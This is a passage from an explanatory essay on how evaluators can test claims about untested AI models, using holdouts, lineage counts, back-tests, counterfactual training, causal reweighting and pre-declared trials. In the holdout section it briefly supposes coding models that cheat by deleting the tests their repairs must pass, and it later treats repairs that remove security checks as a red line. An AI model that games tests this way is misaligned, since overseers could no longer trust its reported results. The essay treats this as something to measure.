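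Categories assigned as a precaution can also mislead anyone who later uses them as evidence of capability. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". This may be a sensible decision, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 has those capabilities. Suppose ten models are assigned to a level, four because they demonstrated an ability and six because evaluators couldn't rule it out. A researcher who assumed all ten had the ability might look for what they have in common and find only that their developers assigned the level cautiously. Developers could prevent this mistake by publishing, with each model's level, whether tests demonstrated the capability or only failed to rule it out.

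## How can a claim about an untested system be tested?

Before the developer trains M's successor, evaluators can test the reasoning behind a claim about it. They can hide some of their existing results, predict them from the rest and check the predictions, or they can build a system like the one the claim describes and test it. Either test is informative only if the cases it checks differ from the cases behind the prediction in the same way that M's successor does.

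### Holdouts that match the claim

To find out whether M will repair other bugs in the same projects, evaluators can hold out a random sample of bugs. That test is too easy for a claim about unfamiliar projects, because a predictor can learn how M does on Django from the Django bugs that remain. Reynolds therefore has evaluators hold out the same kind of unit that the claim is about. For the repair benchmark, that could mean:

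| Claim | What to hold out | What a success leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| M will repair other bugs in the same projects | Random bugs | Other projects |
| M will repair bugs in unfamiliar projects | Whole projects | Other kinds of programming |
| Models that are good at repairs are good at other programming tasks | Whole families of tasks | Models trained in new ways |
| Models from new lineages that pass the benchmark can repair private code | Whole lineages | Later training methods |
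| Next year's models that pass the benchmark can repair private code | Every model released after a cutoff date | Later years |

A prediction method can do well on an easy holdout test but fail completely on a harder one. For example, the text embeddings that Zhou and colleagues tested predicted success well on familiar tasks but did worse than chance on held-out benchmarks.

Choosing the wrong unit also makes evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose evaluators want to show that models in the category "can repair software" don't cheat by deleting the test that a repair has to pass. They give 100 bugs to one model from each of 12 lineages and find no deleted tests in the 1,200 responses. The formula used for Irregular's seven challenges, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure. With *n* = 1,200, the bound is 0.25%.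 But the claim is about untested lineages, and whether a model deletes tests probably depends mostly on how its developer trained it. The evaluators have seen only 12 lineages, so *n* is 12 and the bound is about 22%. If 22% of new lineages produced models that delete tests, the evaluators would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 12.

Testing each model on 10,000 bugs wouldn't lower the 22%. Evaluators would need 59 clean lineages to bring it below 5%. For comparison, the 53 models that Desai and colleagues tested came from 31 families.

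In practice, responses from one lineage are partly correlated. A standard correction divides the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of responses per lineage and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, the 1,200 responses are equivalent to about 110 independent ones. However, evaluators who have seen no failures can't estimate ρ from their data, so the safe choice is to count lineages instead of responses. Even a count of 12 may be too high if some developers trained their models on the outputs of other developers' models.

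Reynolds warns of a similar mistake in studies of prediction. Suppose a firm has tried five models on 200 private bugs each and wants to know whether benchmark scores predict success on its code. It has 1,000 results but only five benchmark scores, one for each model, so it has only five cases for testing that relationship. A formula fitted to all 1,000 results as if they were separate cases will seem far more certain than it should.

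Models with about the same score can differ on a new domain. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether product reviews were favourable, changing only the random seed. The 100 models were about equally accurate on reviews of one kind of product, but their accuracy differed on ten other kinds of review, such as film reviews. The team also tested the models on eight groups of reviews, including one with words like "not". On five of the ten new domains, a formula relating the models' original accuracy to their accuracy on the new domain fitted significantly better when it included these results. Adding results on random subsets didn't help in the same way. Tests of particular skills can therefore distinguish models with the same total score. However, the team measured only how well the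 formula fitted these 100 models, all versions of BERT, and didn't use it to predict the accuracy of new ones.

### Back-testing against a simple trend

Evaluators can test a claim about later models by choosing a past date, making predictions using only what people knew then, and checking them against the models that came afterwards. They have to fix the definition of the category, as well as the predictions, before looking at the later results. If they set the 70% threshold after seeing which later models did well on private code, the back-test will make the category look better than it was.

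The category should also predict better than a simple trend. Benchmark scores have risen for years, so almost any prediction of improvement will come true. Suppose evaluators predict how ten later models will do on private code. Predictions based on the repair category are off by 6 percentage points on average, while predictions from a straight line through earlier scores are off by 5. The category may still be related to success on private code, but the evaluators could have made better predictions from the trend and the models' release dates.

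*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports a large back-test. For each pretraining budget, it estimates a boundary that 98% of models should not exceed after further training. It divides the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fits the boundary in one period and checks it in the next. On average, the share of later models within the boundary differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points. A baseline that used the same boundary for every budget was off by 3.6 points.

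That comparison makes the method look better than it is. A boundary that no model could exceed would cover 100% of models, so it would be off by only 2 points. The researchers also report pinball loss, a measure that penalises a boundary for being too high or too low. By that measure, their boundary's error was about 21% smaller than the baseline's (0.0049 compared with 0.0062). This is better evidence that computation helps to predict what developers can attain.

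The boundary was stable on four of the six benchmarks, but later models kept exceeding it on difficult mathematics problems. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated attainable score on those problems for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A category of models "too small for difficult mathematics" based on the early data would have been badly wrong for later models of the same size.

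In the main back-test, the researchers predicted only one period ahead, and only for budgets within the range they had already seen. This tested whether a boundary would hold for models of familiar sizes released over the next few months, and in mathematics it didn't. The back-test couldn't check a forecast about a much larger model. The researchers also tested about 2,400 open models that weren't on the leaderboard, some from as late as March 2026, and again found the main exceptions in mathematics.

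Other evaluators can run back-tests only if they have detailed records. The archive described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* stores each item's original text separately from the text the model received, along with the model's settings, so an evaluator can check whether an old result and a new one came from the same test. But each dataset covers only 11 to 252 models, and an evaluator who held out the later models from a dataset of 11 would have very few left to learn from.

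Hindsight is a problem even with good records. Someone who tries twenty ways of fitting a trend and reports the one that best matches later results has used those results to choose it. Publishing the prediction before the new models come out, as Ruan and colleagues did, prevents this.

### Building the counterfactual system

Back-testing can't show whether M would have failed with half the training computation. Developers usually change their data, methods and computation together, so past models don't show the effect of changing computation alone. To find out, someone has to train another model with half the computation and everything else the same, then compare it with M. The same method can test claims about training data, model size or tools.

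Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used interventions to forecast emergent abilities, which appear once a model's pretraining loss falls to a certain level. The team found that fine-tuning a model on a task lets it start succeeding at a higher loss, so weaker models can do the task, and that more training examples increase this effect. They described a model's score as

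score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which success begins, and A is how quickly the score rises after that. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They estimated the constants by fine-tuning weak models on different numbers of examples. They then used the formula to calculate E for the few examples that fit in a prompt, and so predicted when ordinary models would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

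Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual loss. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early they could have made the prediction. For MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and for school arithmetic, they needed only models trained with about a quarter of the computation at which models began to succeed. For tests of everyday knowledge and grammar, the figure was about half.

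They also predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction. The predicted loss was only about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion model's, which suggests that a 0.1-nat error could correspond to a large difference in size.

A more recent method, *TuneAhead* (2026), uses short trial runs and statistics about a dataset to predict, before the full run, how well fine-tuning will work. It could help M's developer decide whether to fine-tune M on private code, but it predicts the result for that fine-tuned model, not for later models.

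How well a small trained model can stand in for a frontier model depends on the claim. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), developers often compare mixtures of training data on small models and use the best mixture for a large one, but results from small models aren't always reliable. The paper measures reliability by decision accuracy, which is how often small models lead to the same choice as large ones, and by scaling-law error, which is the gap between a large model's predicted and actual performance. Small models can therefore be useful for choosing the better of two datasets even when they are poor at predicting whether a large model will solve 140 of the 200 bugs.

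Suppose a developer trains a small model only on public code, and it passes the repair benchmark but fails on private bugs. This would show that passing the benchmark doesn't guarantee success on private code. A defender of the category could reply that larger models learn more general methods from the same data. To test that reply, the developer could repeat the experiment at three model sizes. If the gap between public and private scores is about 30 points at each size, a somewhat larger model will probably have a similar gap. If the gap shrinks from 30 to 18 to 9 points, the small model is a poor stand-in for a frontier model. The developer should also train several models of each size, because Yang and colleagues got different results on new domains by changing only the random seed.

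Snell and colleagues used models that differed mainly in size and amount of training data. They warn that their predictions may not hold for models with other architectures or training methods, or for agents that have to combine many skills. All of these limits could apply to M's successor, and its developer may also use more than four times as much computation as it used for M.

Evaluators can intervene more easily by changing a model's input. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that accept images as well as text on ten tasks that they had divided into steps. They asked for the final answer after giving the models correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers, or none. On reasoning tasks, correct answers to the earlier steps raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%, which by their calculation removed 54% of the errors. On spatial tasks, accuracy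 rose only from 56% to 67%. Many of the failures on reasoning tasks came from earlier steps, so the unassisted scores alone don't establish that reasoning was the models' weakest skill.

Such experiments can also show which skill is worth improving. Hu and colleagues found that supplying the single most helpful answer gave 84% of the benefit of supplying all the answers, but it was rarely the answer to the step the models found hardest. A developer who worked on the weakest step might therefore gain very little.

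The 54% may not predict how well models with better skills at the earlier steps would do. Wrong answers also improved reasoning scores in 10 of the 12 models, perhaps by showing them how to divide up the problem, and correct answers may have helped partly in the same way. Some correct answers, but no wrong ones, also came with markings on the image. Supplying an answer also doesn't give a model the skill to find it. The experiment is better evidence about a system in which a reliable tool does the earlier steps.

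Evaluators could give M the file and line where each fault occurs. If M's success rate rose from 73% to 95%, a tool that finds faults reliably should help it a lot. If the rate barely changed, that would refute the claim that M fails mainly because it can't find the faults. The evaluators should run M on all 200 bugs with and without the hint. If they tried the hint only on the 54 bugs M had failed to repair, some of the new successes would be due to the second attempt rather than the hint.

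### Reweighting results for a new setting

A firm's bugs may be a different mixture from the ones in an experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers can apply an experimental result to a new population. In their example, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond equally in both cities, the researchers can weight the result for each age group by its share of New York's population:

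P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

P refers to Los Angeles, P* refers to New York, y is the outcome, and z is age. The notation do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment x instead of observing who chose it.

For M, the treatment could be a debugger, the outcome a successful repair, and z the length of the task. Suppose M with the debugger succeeds on 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. If 80% of a firm's tasks are short, the predicted success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. At a second firm, where 30% are short, it is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%, or 55%. M would meet a 70% requirement at the first firm but not at the second.

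This calculation assumes that M does equally well on tasks of the same length in both places. If unfamiliar private libraries reduce its success on short tasks to 70%, the second firm should expect 49%. The experiment must also have included every kind of task in the firm's mixture. If it had no week-long tasks, the formula can't predict how M would do on them.

Weighting by the wrong variable can make a prediction worse. In another version of the example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill doesn't affect the outcome, but it is related to age. If both cities have the same mixture of ages and New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. A firm could make the same mistake with the length of bug reports. Suppose M repaired 80% of the bugs in an experiment, including 90% of those with short reports and 40% of those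 with long reports, because harder bugs usually need more explanation. At the firm, 70% of reports are long, but only because a form asks for extra details. Weighting by report length gives a prediction of 55%, but if the firm's bugs are no harder than those in the experiment, M should still repair about 80%.

The formula also fails if the treatment changes the variable used for weighting. For instance, a debugger might change how many files M opens, so a firm can't use the number M opens without one. It would need to know how many files M opens with a debugger, and whether M's success for a given number of files is the same at the firm as in the original test.

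Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit situations that require different formulas for applying an experiment's result to another population, so choosing a formula requires knowing what causes what. Researchers draw a diagram of the causes and mark each variable where the causal process might differ between the two populations. They assume that unmarked variables work the same way in both. If researchers have to mark every variable, they can't carry anything over from the experiment.

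The formula gives a prediction that a firm can check, although it doesn't test the assumptions itself. If M repaired only 40 of the second firm's first 100 bugs, the result would be about three standard errors below the predicted 55%. The firm should then conclude that M's success rates on short and long tasks differ from those in the experiment, or that it has misjudged its mixture of tasks. For M's successor, the firm would also need new success rates for short and long tasks, because M's may not apply.

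### Declaring the test in advance

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers find it safer to list threats to a conclusion than to state the assumptions that would justify it. Reynolds asks evaluators to do both in a declaration that they complete before seeing the final results. It describes the source and target using the five fields, lists defeaters (differences that could make the claim false), and says what evidence will count for or against the claim. A firm that plans to use M's successor might write:

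| Entry | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Claim | M's successor will repair at least 70% of eligible bugs in the firm's private code |
| Source | Results on the 200 public bugs from the 30 models that passed, including M |
| Target | One fixed version of the successor, in the firm's harness, on Python bugs reported in the six months after its release |
| Outcome | The firm's engineers accept the repair after one attempt |
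| Possible defeaters | Training on the benchmark's projects, unfamiliar private libraries, more long tasks, or a change to the model during the trial |
| Evidence | The developer's account of the training data, and a trial on 200 eligible bugs from separate parts of the code, with results by task length |
| Supported | At least 152 successful repairs, and no repair that removes a security check |
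| Defeated | At most 128 successful repairs, or any repair that removes a security check |
| Unresolved | Any other result, or a trial that the firm can't complete with the same version |

The numbers 152 and 128 come from exact one-sided 95% bounds. If the successor's true success rate were 70%, it would have less than a 5% chance of making 152 or more repairs, and less than a 5% chance of making 128 or fewer. A result between these numbers, such as M's 146, would leave the claim unresolved.

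A trial of this size can easily fail to settle the question. A successor with a true success rate of 80% would have about a 93% chance of reaching 152, but one with a rate of 73% would have only about a 19% chance. The firm would need about 1,400 bugs to have an 80% chance of supporting the claim for a successor with a 73% rate. It should calculate the number it needs before the trial, so that it can decide whether the trial is worth running.

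An observed defect rate below the limit isn't enough to support a claim. In Reynolds's example, an Ontario law firm adds irrelevant cases to the assistant's search results and finds that 2 of 200 reviewed memos on termination clauses are defective. The observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound on the true rate is 3.11%, just above the firm's 3% limit, so the claim remains unresolved. The firm could test more memos under the same conditions, but it shouldn't add results from an easier condition to lower the bound.

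Breaking the rule about security checks is what Reynolds calls a red line, a failure that good results elsewhere can't offset. Finding no repairs that break it in 200 attempts wouldn't show that they never happen, since the upper bound on their rate would still be about 1.5%. The firm might therefore want to test for them separately.

The firm can gather some of the evidence by sampling its own bugs, but only the developer knows what data it used to train the successor. Reynolds argues that if nobody can observe whether an assumption holds, the claim isn't ready for a confirmatory test. Even a complete declaration can rest on a bad assumption or leave out the difference that matters most.

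The firm can also declare a narrower claim in advance, such as one about bugs that involve a single file, in case the broad claim fails. If it chose the narrower claim only after seeing which bugs the successor had repaired, it would need to test that claim on a new sample.

This trial could support or defeat a claim about one successor, but a claim about the whole category needs results from many lineages. Suppose evaluators claim that at least 80% of new lineages that pass the benchmark will also repair at least 140 of 200 private bugs, and they test one model from each of 14 lineages. The claim is supported if none fails, defeated if six or more fail, and unresolved otherwise. Twelve lineages without a failure wouldn't be enough, because the upper bound on the failure rate would be 22%, above the 20% the claim allows.

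A declaration can also cover the claim that M would have failed with half the training computation. If the developer won't train that version, the declaration has to name substitutes, such as several smaller models trained on M's data, and state in advance which of their results would count against the claim.
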